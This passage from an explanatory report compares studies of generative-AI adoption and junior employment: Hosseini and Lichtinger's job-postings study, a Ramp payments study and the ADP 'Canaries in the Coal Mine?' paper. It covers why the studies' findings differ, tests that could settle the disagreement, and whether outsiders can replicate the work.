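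The most direct challenge to the finding on entry-level jobs also uses Revelio Labs data. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) classified firms as adopters if they advertised for someone to bring AI into their work. In the May 2026 version, they started with 198.8 million job postings and found 603,152 that contained a term such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering". They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 postings for jobs that involved introducing or running generative AI at the firm.

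A firm counts as an adopter after one such posting. By March 2025, 10,433 of their 281,111 firms (3.7 percent) had met this test, but they had 16 percent of the jobs. Employees' profiles support the classification. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of job descriptions that mentioned generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at adopters fell about 9 percent relative to non-adopters in the six quarters from the start of 2023. They also aligned firms by the date of their first AI posting, using the same Callaway and Sant'Anna method as the Ramp study. Junior employment was 8 percent lower eight quarters after the first posting, with no significant difference in the eight quarters before it. Senior employment did not fall comparably.

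Hosseini and Lichtinger traced most of the decline to hiring. Adopters hired four fewer junior workers per quarter than they would have if they had followed the non-adopters' path. They hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the drop was probably around 25 percent of their usual junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger report a drop of about 80 percent, but they appear to divide by an average across all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters.

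### Why the two studies disagree about junior jobs

Both teams measure employment with Revelio Labs' profiles and count the same two seniority levels as junior, so the definition of a junior job does not explain the disagreement. Most other things differ:

| | Job-postings study | Ramp study, low intensity | Ramp study, high intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10,433 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 546 | 193 | 27 |
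| Adoption rule | One posting for an AI role | $100 a month for three months | $100 a month for three months |
| Data end | March 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Comparison firms | Non-adopters | Later adopters | Later adopters |
| Junior employment | 8% lower after eight quarters | 1.7% lower on average, not significant | 12.0% higher on average |

The Ramp study conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger's job-postings study over the 1,664 small firms that spent heavily, but its low-intensity result is compatible with theirs. The decline Hosseini and Lichtinger found begins about two quarters after adoption and reaches 8 percent after eight quarters. If it grew steadily in between, it would average about 3 percent over the whole period. The Ramp study's 95 percent interval for entry-level headcount at low-intensity adopters runs from a fall of 5.1 percent to a rise of 1.8 percent,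 which includes a decline of that size.

The difference in comparison groups is the easiest explanation to test, and Kharazian and colleagues have already published the result. When they compared high-intensity adopters with never-adopters, entry-level headcount was still 11.5 percent higher, so using non-adopters, as Hosseini and Lichtinger did, does not reverse the increase.

Anticipation probably isn't the main explanation either. Junior employment at Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters began to fall in early 2023, when only about 500 of the 10,433 firms had posted an AI job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms slowed junior hiring because they expected AI to take over the work. If Ramp's later adopters also slowed junior hiring before they started paying for AI, earlier adopters would look better when compared with them. But firms that never adopt have less reason to slow hiring,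 and comparing adopters with them gives nearly the same estimate.

Firm size may explain why the two studies' results differ. A 500-person company may have a department of junior analysts whose work AI can do, while a 27-person firm may need its first support agent. The job-postings study includes few very small firms because it requires each firm to have at least 20 new positions between 2021 and early 2025. Each team could test this explanation by estimating results separately for firms of different sizes. If junior employment falls at large firms and rises at small ones in both studies, firm size is the likely explanation.

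Firms counted as adopters because they pay for AI may be at a different stage, or have different plans, from firms counted because they advertise for someone to introduce it. A startup may buy AI tools as it expands, while a large company may hire an AI specialist to run a department with fewer people. In that case, neither study would isolate the effect of AI itself.

The postings rule also misses most firms that use AI. If 18 percent of Hosseini and Lichtinger's firms used AI, about one in seven of their "non-adopters" would be users. They argue that this misclassification makes their estimated decline in junior employment too small. That is right if AI also reduces junior employment at the misclassified firms. But if those firms add junior staff, as Ramp's high-intensity adopters do, the misclassification makes the estimated decline too large.

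**Dates.** The job-postings study ends 11 months before the Ramp study, so it misses firms that first adopted AI when better tools came out in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger also downloaded the profiles again in April 2026, more than a year after their last month of data, which gave workers longer to record that they had left a job. To test whether these differences matter, Kharazian and colleagues could end their panel in March 2025 and use a newer copy of the profiles. If the 12 percent gain shrank, later adopters or late profile updates would explain part of the disagreement.

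The most informative test would apply both adoption rules to the same firms. Revelio Labs has job postings as well as profiles, so the economists could identify which of the 21,559 firms had advertised for an AI role. They could then compare firms of similar size that only paid for AI, only advertised, did both or did neither. With data, dates and firm size held constant, any remaining disagreement would come from the adoption rule.

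The Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, gives some reason to expect mixed results. It finds that firms that integrated AI more broadly performed better commercially, but that firms that used it in more business functions, or invested more in changing their operations, were also more likely to report that it had reduced employment. Only 2 percent of firms reported this, and a firm that cuts some jobs because of AI may still grow overall.

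### Payroll records by occupation

The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the ADP payroll study to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations has fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022, while employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations has grown by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

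The 19 percent gap is not directly comparable with the researchers' earlier figure of 16 percent, which adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 on the new measure. The new measure is simpler and needs fewer assumptions, but without the firm-level adjustment, part of the 19 percent could come from firms with many exposed jobs hiring less in general. The researchers say that estimates with the adjustment still point in the same direction.

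They find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy and no similar gap for experienced workers. They also caution that the gap shrinks when they control for the education levels of occupations, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. They describe the results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them.

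Junior jobs can grow at heavy AI users while shrinking in exposed occupations nationally. High-intensity adopters in the linked sample had about 16,500 entry-level workers in total, so a 12 percent gain is only about 2,000 jobs. The two studies also count different people, since the Ramp study's entry-level group includes workers of any age in any occupation.

The software results fit less well, because entry-level engineering is highly exposed to AI but grew by 6.3 percent at high-intensity adopters. Revelio Labs' data include occupation codes, so Kharazian and colleagues could make a closer comparison. They could check whether entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations at each firm grew in number more slowly than other entry-level staff.

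### Can outsiders repeat the study?

Outsiders can license the workforce data. Hosseini and Lichtinger obtained Revelio Labs' profiles and postings through Wharton Research Data Services, a platform that many universities subscribe to. Ramp's payments and AI vendor list are not available, and Kharazian and colleagues have not published their code. An exact replication would require Ramp's own merchant database as well as the raw payments, because Ramp uses that database to identify sellers.

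Another card or bill-payment company could still test the method by applying the published adoption rule to its own customers and matching them to Revelio Labs' data by web domain. It would have to draw up its own vendor list, so a different result could come from the list, the customers or a flaw in the original study. Ramp could allow a more exact check by letting an independent economist rerun the analysis on Ramp's systems.

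The other company datasets are also hard to get. OpenAI's customer records are internal. ADP's payroll records are confidential too, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a dashboard of trends from them by age and AI exposure, and updates it as new data arrive. No similar dashboard exists for headcount at firms that adopt AI.

Ramp says the work "is not final" and promises updates with more data and more outcomes. No revision, independent replication or detailed published critique seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest thing to a critique is a footnote in the new ADP paper, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparisons of adopting and non-adopting firms promising. They warn, however, that firms choose whether to adopt, that adoption is hard to measure, that firms may change their hiring before adopting, and that adopters may affect employment at other firms.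 They do not single out the Ramp study there, though they cite it elsewhere in the paper.
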